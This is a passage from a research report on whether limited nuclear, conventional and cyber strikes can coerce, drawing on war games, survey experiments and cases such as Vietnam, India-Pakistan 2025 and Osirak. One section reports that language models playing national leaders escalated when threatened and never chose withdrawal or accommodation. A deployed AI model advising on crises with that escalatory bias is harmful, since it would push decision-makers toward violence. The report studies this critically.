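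Able Archer 83, another well-known exercise from that year, provides even less evidence, because its scenario required a limited nuclear attack to fail. NATO had designed the exercise to practise the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, the limited attack did not stop the enemy, and commanders went on to a much larger one.

### Why American officials held back

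*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) uses declassified records to study Cold War games in which senior American officials faced a possible nuclear war. It finds that players decided against nuclear attacks partly because they feared nuclear retaliation, but some also worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

The last reason is a problem for supporters of limited options. If conventional bombs can destroy three airfields behind a Soviet advance, the main reason to use nuclear warheads is the message they send. But players who chose conventional weapons because they were more effective were judging the strike by its military results, as the officers who drafted limited options in the 1970s had.

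Real presidents have been just as reluctant. In *Article Review 120*, a review of Pauly's study, Ludvik (2019) points out that the historical record supports an almost unqualified no to the question in Pauly's title. That makes the players' behaviour more believable, although no president has faced a Soviet breakthrough in Germany. In Proud Prophet, Weinberger used nuclear weapons only when the front was giving way and NATO doctrine provided for it. In the 1974 game about Iran, the players already had permission from the game's White House to use them. Officials may hold back when the choice is open, but be less likely to when their army is collapsing and an existing plan provides for nuclear use.

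Pauly could use only surviving records that the government had released. Many traditional games also end once someone uses a nuclear weapon, so they provide evidence about the decision to fire but not about how the opponent responds.

### Do smaller weapons make nuclear use more likely?

Most of the archived games were played once, with no comparison group, so nobody can tell which feature of a scenario caused a decision. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) addresses this problem with 425 runs of a short online game, SIGNAL, to test whether players would use nuclear weapons more often if they had less destructive ones.

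In the war game Reddie and Goldblum ran, three players each govern an invented country on a map of hexagons. Over five rounds they score points by building towns and bases, gathering resources and avoiding territorial losses. Two of the players have nuclear weapons. In 209 games, those two had only high-yield weapons, which permanently destroy six hexagons each. In the other 216, they also had low-yield weapons, which destroy one hexagon, and electromagnetic-pulse weapons, which disable whatever is on one. The researchers recruited players from a Berkeley laboratory, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and other sources.

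In the game, players signal before acting by giving up a token to lay a card face down. Opponents can see from its colour that a nuclear strike may be coming, but not which weapon it is or where it will land. Critics of the W76-2 warhead feared that a Russian radar operator would face the same confusion.

The published coefficients imply that players used nuclear weapons in about 73 percent of games, both with and without the small weapons. When Reddie and Goldblum left out each game's final round, in which players could attack without fear of retaliation, the figures were 61 percent without the small weapons and 66 percent with them, a gap that chance could easily explain. The margin of error is wide even with 425 games. Counting every round, the small weapons could have cut the odds of nuclear use by a third or raised them by more than half.

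A companion survey produced a different result. Its 208 respondents advised a leader when a rival planned a military base in a neighbouring country, when an unknown attacker launched a cyberattack, and when the rival made a nuclear threat. Some respondents had only high-yield weapons available, and others also had lower-yield ones. The table shows the share of each group that gave each kind of advice, calculated from the coefficients that Reddie and Goldblum report.

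| Advice | High-yield weapons only | Smaller weapons added |
|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear use | 33% | 64% |
| High-yield nuclear use | 33% | 20% |
| Nuclear use as the first choice | 9% | 15% |

Offering smaller weapons nearly doubled the share of people who recommended some nuclear use, and people partly chose them in place of larger ones. The difference in first choices was small enough that it could be due to chance. This roughly matches Powell's result that smaller options are easier to choose and may make an exchange more likely. But respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, and those offered the smaller weapons had more nuclear actions to choose from, which may explain some of the increase. The game was a harder test of whether people would choose the smaller weapons, because players had to give something up to play each card and opponents could retaliate.

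One weakness of SIGNAL is that players lost only points when a hexagon was destroyed. This may be why online players used nuclear weapons in nearly three games out of four, while Pauly's officials mostly refused to use them. Inexperience seems a less likely explanation, because overall nuclear use was not significantly different in games with more players who had worked in national security, and players in those games used high-yield weapons more. Reddie and Goldblum also measured only whether players used nuclear weapons, so their results do not show whether destroying one hexagon makes an opponent back down.

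### Cyber weaknesses in nuclear command

Ball expected that leaders who feared losing their command systems would feel pressure to fire while they still could. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested a modern version of this fear with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of an invented state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong nuclear rival, and faced one mild crisis and one more serious one.

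The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four situations. Some teams had an exploit, a secret way to hack the rival's nuclear command network. Some learned that their own network had a vulnerability hackers could use. Some had both, and some had neither. The researchers recorded whether each team used nuclear weapons, attacked the rival's nuclear forces by other means, put its own nuclear forces on alert, or let junior commanders or automatic systems launch them.

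Teams that feared for their own command system did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. Some of them delegated or automated the decision to launch, which protects the ability to retaliate but makes an unintended launch more likely. The researchers worried more about the teams with an exploit, because confidence in it encouraged those teams to raise nuclear alerts and plan aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces.

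These results count against the strongest version of Ball's fear, that vulnerability leads straight to a first strike, but they support a weaker version, that precautions against losing control end up reducing it. A government that relies on brinkmanship might even see reduced control as an advantage. In survey experiments, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them.

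The players knew about their exploit or vulnerability only from what the organisers told them, and real hackers and defenders rarely get such a clear briefing. Each team made one joint decision, so the number of teams matters more than the number of players, and dividing 115 teams among four situations leaves about 29 in each. The finding about overconfidence is still useful for thinking about sabotage, because teams that expected their hack to work took bigger risks elsewhere.

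### Does the type of attack matter more than the damage?

In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), a survey experiment on the American public, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that respondents were less willing to escalate in response to a cyberattack than to a conventional or nuclear attack with comparable effects. The experiment tested an assumption analysts often make, that an attack should be judged by its effects, so that a power station destroyed by malware counts the same as one destroyed by a bomb.

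A firebreak is a gap between kinds of attack that people are reluctant to cross. Under a definition quoted in Hoover Institution slides on cyber strategy (2020), a conflict escalates only when it crosses a threshold that at least one side considers significant. A cyberattack can therefore do as much harm as a bomb without being an escalation, if the victim does not think it crosses such a threshold.

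Damage also matters. In another survey experiment, which asked Americans about possible strikes by their own side, expected civilian deaths affected support more than any other factor. But when deaths and military effectiveness were the same, respondents still strongly preferred some types of weapon to others, and they liked cyberattacks best. The public seems to care about both damage and weapon type, so a low-yield warhead might gain some acceptance by killing fewer people but still meet resistance because it is nuclear.

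An attack that makes people less eager to retaliate may also give them less reason to give in, which is a drawback for an attacker who wants to coerce. Kreps and Schneider measured people's willingness to retaliate but not their willingness to give in. They also surveyed the public, whereas a few leaders with secret intelligence and little time would decide how to respond to a real attack.

### Language models as players

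Because human experts are expensive to gather, researchers have begun using AI systems in their place. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne (not the Payne who writes with Costlow) had three leading language models play opposing leaders. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose accommodation or withdrawal.

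There are good reasons not to apply this result to human leaders, although if they did behave this way, limited strikes would almost never coerce anyone. Payne has himself argued that machines lack the bodily and emotional basis of human judgement about war. A model playing a president has no family at risk and no fear of dying. Its training text also probably includes Schelling and Kahn, so it may be repeating them when it reasons like a strategist. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared expert humans with language models in the same kind of simulation and found differences in their behaviour.

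Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, note that such experiments with AI models have produced alarming headlines, including some about "bloodthirsty" AI. The experiments are more useful for learning how the models would act, which matters if governments start asking them for advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) takes this approach by testing models' tendencies on escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control.

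### How opponents respond to the first strike

Only two of these human games offer much evidence of how an opponent interprets a limited strike. In the 1974 Iran game, the Soviet players understood the American message. In Proud Prophet, both sides could explain themselves over the hotline, but neither believed the other. Assurance seems to have been what was missing in that game.

Neither game produced a clear case of an opponent giving in. The Soviet team came closest in one account of the Iran game, where it used only conventional weapons. In the other account, it responded with nuclear weapons, as the Soviet team did in Proud Prophet. These results support Powell's view that a limited strike can draw a limited reply, at least at first, more than they support the hope in NSDM-242 that a limited strike would end the war.

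Two games in which Americans played both sides cannot establish how often limited strikes would work. Other games may have ended differently and still be classified. The lack of real stakes is harder to correct for, because it could bias the results in either direction. Players who face no real danger may use nuclear weapons too easily, as the SIGNAL players seem to have done. They may also refuse a humiliating demand more easily than a real leader would, since their country will not suffer for it.

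The results on first use are more robust. American officials repeatedly held back from using nuclear weapons in the games, even though designers often wrote scenarios to draw players towards them. A president might therefore hesitate to order even a small strike, and a Soviet leader who knew that would have less reason to fear one. But the officials were deciding whether to start a nuclear war, so their caution does not show that they would have backed down after someone else had started it.

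## Historical cases: limited conventional strikes meant as messages

Several governments have used small conventional strikes to send a message while holding back much larger forces. These strikes have the same structure as limited nuclear strikes, and unlike players in a war game, the governments involved have something real to lose. To judge such a strike, it helps to know what the attacker demanded, what it held back, how the target interpreted the attack and what happened next.

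### Rolling Thunder and graduated pressure

In February 1964 Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, proposed threatening to bomb North Vietnam's industry. He expected Hanoi to rein in the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, because Ho Chi Minh now had "an industrial complex to protect". Ford's *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* recounts what happened to the proposal. Ford was a CIA estimates officer who sat on several of the groups that reviewed Vietnam policy.

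Such proposals grew into a strategy known as graduated pressure. The United States would begin with light bombing and increase it in steps. Each step would leave most of North Vietnam intact, and its leaders would have to decide whether to lose more of it.

Robert Johnson, who worked for Rostow, led a group of intelligence officers who spent about two weeks studying whether this would work and concluded, with some qualifications, that it would not. They thought Hanoi's leaders cared more about controlling all of Vietnam than about keeping their factories, and so would meet American escalation with their own. If Washington was then unwilling to go further, it would struggle to find a "graceful way out". The group disagreed with Rostow about how much Hanoi stood to gain by carrying on, which he had put far too low. Ford says the group's report had no effect on policy, though a copy later reached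 George Ball, the under secretary of state, who used it in his own papers against the bombing.

In April the Joint Chiefs tested the same idea in a war game, SIGMA I-64. The American team bombed the North heavily, but the North kept increasing its military pressure on the South. By the end, the Americans had to choose between widening the war, which they believed risked bringing in China, and backing down and losing prestige. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, angrily claimed that someone had rigged the game. Two CIA officers who had played in it wrote in a private memo that the Viet Cong drew most of their strength from inside South Vietnam, so the insurgency might continue even if Hanoi did everything Washington asked.

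SIGMA I-64 was one of a series of wargames that ran from 1962 to 1967. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, find that the games kept ending in a costly stalemate even when the organisers changed the scenario, the rules and the players. After the 1962 game, the communist team said that it had meant to win "even though it might take years", while the Americans seemed to want only to avoid losing. Ball cited one of the games in 1964 when he asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why anyone was still considering air strikes. McNamara objected that the games gave too much weight to human emotion and too little to rational calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went beyond him to President Johnson.

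The United States then carried out much the same plan as in these games, which was an unusual test of their results. The bombing campaign, Rolling Thunder, began in March 1965. Parks (1982) lists three objectives: to slow the movement of men and supplies into the South and make it more costly, to raise South Vietnamese morale, and to make a point to the North Vietnamese. Only the last was a signal. The original plan was for eight weeks of strikes on a restricted set of targets. According to Rolling Thunder Remembered's *Operation Rolling Thunder*, American aircraft would step up their attacks north of the 19th parallel if Hanoi kept supporting the insurgency. That area, which includes Hanoi and the port of Haiphong, was the hostage. The campaign lasted more than three and a half years.

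Johnson also tried to provide assurance. He stopped the bombing for about five days in May 1965, and again for 37 days from Christmas Eve that year, hoping for a response. Hanoi denounced both pauses as tricks and demanded an unconditional end to the bombing before any talks. A pause could show that Washington was able to stop, but Hanoi could not know whether the bombing would resume, and both times it did. North Vietnam finally agreed to talk in April 1968, days after Johnson had ended the bombing of most of its territory. Defenders of the campaign can fairly say that a halt mattered to Hanoi only because the bombing hurt. But the talks began without the North Vietnamese withdrawal from the South that Washington wanted.

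Another explanation, from LeMay's side, was that Johnson had bombed too gently. Clodfelter gives this some support in *Air Power and Limited War*. He concludes that Rolling Thunder did little for Johnson's goal of an independent, non-communist South Vietnam, partly because of Johnson's political controls. He also finds that Rolling Thunder and the two Linebacker bombing campaigns of 1972 differed significantly as political instruments. But by 1972 the United States was asking for much less, and the agreement it signed in January 1973 let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South. So comparing the campaigns can't separate the effect of heavier bombing from the effect of a smaller demand.

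### India and Pakistan, 2019 to 2025

Unlike North Vietnam, India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons. Since 2016, India has responded to attacks in the part of Kashmir it administers by striking what it says are militant bases across the Line of Control. After a bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitaries at Pulwama in February 2019, Indian aircraft struck near Balakot, inside undisputed Pakistani territory. Pakistan responded with air strikes the next day, shot down an Indian aircraft and captured the pilot. It sent him home two days later, and neither government escalated further.

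The next round escalated much further. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist spot in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. In the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), political scientist Christopher Clary reconstructs the four days of fighting that followed and includes many warnings about the quality of the evidence. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* adds counts of the places Pakistan attacked.

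| Night | Indian action | Pakistani action |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 May | Strikes on nine sites linked to militants, none of them military | Shoots down up to four Indian aircraft |
| 7–8 May | Drones against air defences, including a radar at Lahore | Drones against 15 locations |
| 8–9 May | Drones against four air defence sites | Drones and missiles against 36 locations |
| 9–10 May | Missiles and drones against at least 11 military sites, many of them air bases | Ballistic missiles and larger drones against air bases |

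An Indian spokesperson called the first strikes "focused, measured, and non-escalatory". India says it also used the military hotline to tell Pakistan that it would stop there if Pakistan did. But two of the nine targets were in cities in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland, which most people had thought too sensitive for India to hit. India chose those locations to show that nowhere was safe, even as it tried to show restraint in what it hit. Pakistan responded to the threat rather than the restraint. NSDM-242 contains a similar conflict between showing seriousness and showing restraint.

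Clary thinks India's restraint may also have contributed to its aircraft losses. Attacking Pakistan's air defences first would have killed soldiers and undermined the message, so the Indian pilots flew while those defences were intact. He also points out that the fighting could have ended that morning, after India had punished Pakistan and Pakistan had shot down Indian jets. Pakistan's leaders apparently decided that this was not enough.

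After that, the two governments had trouble agreeing on which side was retaliating. Pakistan publicly denied the drone attack of 7–8 May. India said its reply was in the "same domain, with the same intensity", but it looked like fresh aggression to Pakistanis who believed their government's denial. Even Pakistanis who didn't believe it might have thought India's reply disproportionate, since Pakistan's drones had gone to fairly small Indian cities and India's went to Lahore and Karachi.

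The most dangerous strike, on the last night, was on Nur Khan air base, just outside Pakistan's capital and just over a mile from the organisation that plans the country's nuclear operations. An Indian air marshal said India had wanted to "strike where it would hurt". For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former officers from the two countries. Former Indian officers told her the strike was not aimed at nuclear facilities, though one described its location as a message that India could reach anywhere. She notes that Pakistan could have read it as a threat to decapitate its nuclear command. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, that the attack "left us with no option but to retaliate".

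The two governments agreed to a ceasefire on the afternoon of 10 May. American officials had been worried since the previous day, when new intelligence led Vice President JD Vance to telephone the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi. On the morning of 10 May, Reuters reported that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. Within about three hours, the defence minister said that no meeting had been scheduled. Between the report and the denial, US secretary of state Marco Rubio seems to have obtained Pakistan's agreement to a ceasefire. Clary thinks the announcement of the meeting may have prompted Rubio's crucial call to Pakistan's army chief. If so, a hint of nuclear risk affected Washington, which then pressed both sides. A war between Washington and Moscow would have had no such outside power, so the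 planners of NSDM-242 could not have counted on one.

India wanted Pakistan to stop supporting militants. Pakistan denies supporting them, so it could not openly comply without admitting that it had, and the ceasefire did not require it to comply. Modi spoke of a "new normal" in which India would answer terrorism with force and ignore "nuclear blackmail". Pakistani officials said their counterstrikes had restored deterrence. One of McClafferty's interviewees expected the next confrontation to begin at the level of violence the two countries had reached on 10 May. Each government came away believing it had controlled the escalation, which may make both bolder next time.

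### Israel and Iran in 2024

On 1 April 2024 Israel bombed an Iranian consular building in Damascus and killed several senior officers. Iran retaliated on 13 April with hundreds of drones and missiles, its first direct attack on Israel from its own soil. It launched slow drones first, which gave the defenders hours of warning. Israel, the United States and their partners shot down nearly everything, and nobody died. Before the attack was over, Iran's mission to the United Nations announced that Tehran considered the matter closed, and threatened a much harsher response if Israel struck again. Six days later Israel carried out one small strike near Isfahan, Iranian officials played it down, and the exchange ended.

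Tallis (2025), in *Chicken Versus Bumper Cars in Conflict Escalation*, argues that Iran may have designed the attack to fail. He compares Schelling's brinkmanship to a game of chicken, in which both drivers could be killed and the one who tolerates more risk wins. In bumper cars, neither driver expects serious damage, so a government can put on a show of force for its own public and its allies at little risk. This requires the other side to have good air defences and plenty of warning. Tallis puts in the same category Iran's missile attack on an American base in Qatar in June 2025, which followed the US bombing of Iranian nuclear sites.

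He classes Iran's next attack on Israel as a game of chicken. On 1 October 2024, after Israel had killed the leaders of Hamas and Hezbollah, Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles, without the slow drones of its earlier attack. Two people died, and the damage cost tens of millions of dollars. Israel responded that month with a larger attack on Iranian air defences and missile factories.

Experts disagree about whether Iran was holding back in October. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, called the attack "defeated and ineffective". The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Misinterpret Iran's signals of restraint at your peril* treats the low damage as a deliberate way to avoid a spiral of revenge. But the Modern War Institute's *Iran's October Surprise* describes dozens of missiles landing in the Tel Aviv area, apparently because Israel was saving its interceptors. If Iran was relying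 on Israel to stop the missiles, it was taking a serious gamble. Tallis's reading of October is therefore more convincing, although there is little evidence of Iran's intentions in either attack.

The ambiguity is a disadvantage for the attacker, because outsiders cannot tell an attack that was meant to fail from one that simply failed. Tallis expects such shows of force to lose their effect with repetition, because the defender may conclude that the attacker cannot do any better, and then feel free to escalate. Later events fit this, but other things had changed too. In June 2025, Israel went to war with Iran and exposed what the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) calls fragile Iranian air defences. By then, Israel had also badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally.

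### Ending an exchange and winning a concession

The exchanges of 2019, April 2024 and May 2025 all ended quickly, which seems to support the idea that governments can exchange limited strikes and then stop. But to end them, each side only had to stop shooting, without handing anything over, and both could tell their publics that they had won.

A concession, in which the target gives up something it would otherwise have kept, is harder to get. Washington sought one from Hanoi for more than three years without success. India sought one from Pakistan and settled for a ceasefire. The strike on three airfields in the earlier German example would also need to win a concession, since Soviet troops would have to halt a successful advance.

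Low damage helps to end an exchange, but it can also make a concession less likely, as Kissinger complained about mild nuclear options in 1974. A strike that wins no immediate concession may still discourage future attacks. Clary thinks the losses of May 2025 will probably make India and Pakistan more cautious for a while, and that this was one of India's main aims. This deterrent effect is difficult to measure because nobody can count the attacks that did not happen.

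### Do nuclear weapons help a state get its way?

Three cases can't establish how often coercion works, so political scientists have also counted outcomes across larger sets of cases. In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) use 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened to use force if refused. They count a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. They exclude demands states made when already at war.

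| | Nuclear-armed challengers | Other challengers |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% |
| Estimated success rate, other factors being equal | 29% | 41% |
| Made a show of force during the crisis | 78% | 74% |
| Demanded territory or a change of leadership | 51% | 72% |

Nuclear-armed states did no better than others, and possibly worse. The gap in the second row is small enough to be due to chance. Having nuclear weapons when the target had none did not help either. Nuclear-armed states succeeded only ten times, in seven crises. Their failures include the 1964 American demand that North Vietnam stop supporting the Viet Cong, and India's 2001 demand that Pakistan suppress terrorist groups.

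Sechser and Fuhrmann explain this by saying that threats to use nuclear weapons are hard to believe, because the weapons are no good for seizing things, using them would do the challenger enormous political damage, and the challenger's survival is rarely at stake. The result held when they included cases in which the challenger used a little force, killing fewer than 100 people on the target's side. Those cases are closer to a limited strike, though still far from a nuclear one.

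Other researchers have found that states with nuclear superiority win more of their crises. Much of the disagreement comes from the data those studies use, a general list of international crises. Sechser and Fuhrmann say that about 85 percent of the crises on the list contain no coercive threat. The list also doesn't separate wins by force from wins by threat. In 1991, for example, the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait by force after Iraq rejected its ultimatum.

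Sechser and Fuhrmann's data have weaknesses. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, reviewer Kyle Beardsley points out that ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could distort the comparison. He also questions how Sechser and Fuhrmann decide which state is the challenger, citing the Cuban missile crisis.

The most important criticism is that the data provide little evidence about nuclear threats, because in most of the episodes a state that owned nuclear weapons made a threat that had nothing to do with them. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, looked for cases in which a government demanded a change and openly or tacitly threatened to use a nuclear weapon if refused. They found ten such threats since 1945 and judged three to be plausible successes: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis, and a Soviet threat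 to China in 1969. That is enough to reject the view that nuclear coercion never works, but with only ten cases, a success rate of 30 percent is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent.

### How leaders choose their crises

All of these counts also suffer from selection bias. The observed cases are not a random sample, because governments consider their chances when deciding what to demand and whether to fight. Suppose a strong state demands 80 square miles of a disputed valley and gets it half the time, while a weak state demands 20 and also gets it half the time. Their success rates are the same, even though strength has won the first state four times as much land on average. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked one version of this problem, whether nuclear states pick harder fights, and found that nuclear states made fewer demands over territory or leadership than other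 states did. But their measure of stakes records what kind of thing a state demanded, not how much of it.

According to Downes and Glaser's *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, governments that care little about a crisis, or are badly outmatched, give way early. Those that remain tend to be well matched in commitment and capability, so the outcome depends on what each learns about the other during the crisis and can't be predicted from the size of their arsenals. This selection doesn't apply to a target that did not see the nuclear threat coming, such as Japan in 1945, their main example, because it never had the chance to back out. Soviet leaders would not have been surprised, since Schlesinger had publicly announced the policy of limited options. An American strike would have fallen on a government that had already considered the possibility and advanced anyway.

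Selection also affects how safe limited strikes appear. Leaders tend to order them when they expect to keep control, so the record of strikes leaves out crises in which leaders felt less sure and did nothing. McClafferty finds that India and Pakistan both saw escalation as controllable in May 2025, which encouraged them to take more risks with conventional weapons. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. India was also careful not to mass ground troops for an invasion, which would have crossed one of Pakistan's nuclear red lines.

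That record is also short. Clary counts only three serious and deadly conflicts fought directly between nuclear-armed states: China and the Soviet Union in 1969, and India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025. None led to nuclear use, but even if each had carried a 20 percent chance of it, there would have been about a 50 percent chance of all three ending without it (0.8^3 = 0.51).

A president deciding on a limited nuclear strike would probably be in a worse position than any of these leaders. Modi chose the time and the targets, and he could have stopped after the first night without losing any territory. The planners of the 1970s imagined a president whose army was already losing.

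## Sabotage and cyber operations as coercive signals

India announced its May 2025 strikes on Pakistan and said which kinds of target it had avoided. Governments that sabotage a rival's technology usually hide or deny the attack, so the victim has to work out whether a malfunction was deliberate. The closest precedents for sabotaging an AI project are attacks on nuclear programmes.

Sabotage can delay a programme without coercing anyone, and it can do so even if the victim never learns of the attack. Broken equipment and missed deadlines are evidence of delay, but showing coercion would require evidence of a decision by the victim, such as an order to stop enriching uranium or to admit inspectors.

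### Can a secret attack send a message?

*Covert Communication*, by Carson and Yarhi-Milo, argues that leaders can send signals to a rival through secret action. One of its examples is Richard Nixon's bombing of Cambodia, which he hid from the American public but could not hide from the North Vietnamese troops it hit. Many other scholars have treated secrecy as an alternative to signalling, because a leader who acts in secret avoids the public commitment that would make it harder to back down.

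Austin Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue in "Covert Communication" that a rival can understand a covert act as a signal because its own soldiers and spies can see it. The rival can also believe the signal, because the sponsor spends money it will not get back and risks exposure at home and retaliation abroad. The paper's cases include American aid to rebels in Angola and Afghanistan, where allies and opponents judged American resolve partly by what Washington did in secret.

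Secrecy can also show restraint. According to a review published by ISSF, Carson's book *Secret Wars* argues that governments intervene covertly to keep hawkish publics from demanding escalation, and that even enemies sometimes choose not to expose what they know. For example, Washington kept quiet about Soviet pilots fighting American ones over Korea. Israel similarly said nothing after it bombed a reactor in eastern Syria in September 2007. The Syrian government could pretend that little had happened, and it did not retaliate.

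These cases are better evidence that secrecy can keep a conflict limited than that it can win a concession. Hanoi did not protest loudly about Cambodia, since that would have meant admitting its troops were there, but it kept fighting. Aid to rebels is also easier to notice than sabotage, because soldiers can examine a captured American missile, while an engineer looking at a burnt-out generator may not realise the damage was deliberate.

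A victim that recognises sabotage may be able to guess the attacker's demand without knowing exactly who the attacker is. Iranian officials who found malware in an enrichment plant could guess that the attacker, whether the United States or Israel, wanted enrichment to stop. But they would also need a promise that the plant would be left alone if they complied, and only the attacker can make that promise.

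### Why cyber operations coerce poorly

In *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, Borghard and Lonergan (2017) compare cyber operations with the usual requirements for coercion, which are close to Schelling's. They conclude that cyber power is a weak tool of coercion on its own but can help when a state combines it with other kinds of pressure. Gomez (2018), in *Coercion and Cyberspace*, also finds that cyberspace gives attackers advantages but that several things hinder successful coercion there.

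The December 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid illustrates two of the difficulties. Hackers cut electricity to about 230,000 people for up to six hours. Ukraine blamed Russia, but nobody announced a demand. Analysts have suggested that the attack was revenge for sabotaged power lines to Crimea, a warning about Russian-owned energy companies, or a test of a weapon. Ukraine's government could not comply without knowing what the attackers wanted, and losing power for a few hours gave it little reason to try.

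Reassurance may be even harder, because a hacker who promises to leave a network cannot easily prove having left, whereas a government can recall its bombers and let satellites photograph them on the runway. In the earlier formula for coercion, s, the chance of further harm after complying, therefore stays close to q, the chance of further harm after refusing.

Cyberattacks may still be safer to try than bombs, since Americans in the survey experiment described earlier were less willing to escalate over them.

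### The cost of revealing a secret weapon

A government that threatens to disable a rival's centrifuges may have to prove that it can. A demonstration or a detailed description would help the rival's engineers find the weakness. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long describe this as a trade-off between signalling a secret capability for political advantage and concealing it so that it still works in a war. Their *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) introduces the problem through *Dr. Strangelove*, the film in which the Soviet Union builds a device to deter any attack but has not yet told anyone about it.

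Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it, and if they doubt that the adversary could counter it. Capabilities that rely on software flaws often don't meet the second condition. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, used four flaws in Windows that Microsoft had not known about. Microsoft fixed the flaws after researchers found the malware.

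Suppose an attacker has three secret ways into a network. It uses one, and the victim finds and closes it. While searching, the victim also has a 50% chance of finding each of the other two. On average the attacker is left with one (2 × 0.5), so its first small attack has used up two-thirds of its reserve. By contrast, firing three warheads in the earlier German example left the United States with thousands.

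This problem is less serious for physical attacks. Iran knew for years that the United States had bombs for destroying deep bunkers, but that knowledge did not protect its existing plants. Digging deeper takes years. A saboteur who wants to hold credible further attacks in reserve may therefore have to threaten something more violent than hacking, which gives up much of the restraint that made hacking attractive.

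### How often cyber operations change behaviour

Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness tested these arguments in their 2018 book *Cyber Strategy*. They classified about 190 known cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 as disruption, espionage or degradation (damage to the target's systems), and recorded whether the target made a concession. Only about one in twenty produced a concession. A review in Comment Central describes the book as an attempt to refute official warnings of crippling attacks, and quotes its view that activity in cyberspace consists mostly of "limited coercive operations".

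The figure understates how often deliberate coercion works because it includes espionage, in which the attacker usually wants to go unnoticed, not to win a concession. If half of the operations were espionage and none of those produced a concession, the rate among the rest would be about one in ten. The data also omit operations that stayed secret, including any that led to a private concession.

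North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures is hard to classify as a coercive success. The hackers demanded that the company drop a comedy about killing North Korea's leader, and threatened violence against cinemas that showed it. Sony cancelled the release, then put the film online and in a few hundred cinemas within about a week. The concession was temporary, and the cinemas had been responding to a threat of physical attack rather than to the hack.

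In *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Zhukov (2019) looked for a different effect, that of cyberattacks on fighting already under way. They compiled a dated list of about 1,800 cyberattacks and 26,000 physical attacks by the Ukrainian and pro-Russian sides between 2014 and 2016, then tested whether cyberattacks by one side preceded changes in the other's battlefield operations. If the cyberattacks worked as coercion, a wave of them should have led to a measurable drop in the other side's operations.

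"Invisible Digital Front", a study by Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov, found that cyberattacks during the war in Ukraine had little or no effect on the physical fighting. Physical attacks by one side tended to provoke physical attacks by the other, so the method could detect a reaction when there was one. Hackers had trouble even responding to events on the battlefield. Data from Syria's civil war gave similar results. But many of the cyberattacks in Ukraine were crude, such as defacing websites or flooding them with traffic, so the study is weaker evidence about a sophisticated attack on one valuable facility.

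Russia had much better tools when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Carnegie Endowment judges that Russia's disruptive and destructive cyberattacks may have contributed modestly to the initial invasion but did negligible damage after that. By then Russia was trying to conquer territory by force, and losing some data is unlikely to make a government yield when it is already under bombardment.

### Osirak and what Iraq did next

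On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Israel announced the attack the next day, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction. The strike was brute force, since Iraq could do nothing to save the reactor, but Begin's statement added a threat about future programmes.

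Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor blocked the route to a bomb that Israel had feared, because Iraq never rebuilt the reactor. Historians disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb overall. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi documents and interviews with Iraqi scientists to argue that it may have hastened one. She found that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option before the attack but had no fully committed programme. Osirak was also poorly suited to making plutonium in secret, because French technicians and international inspectors were on site.

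After the attack, Saddam Hussein put more money and people into a secret programme to enrich uranium. Its scientific leader, Jafar Dhia Jafar, had been in detention until that year. The new programme did not depend on a single visible reactor, and foreign intelligence agencies missed much of it. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the programme.

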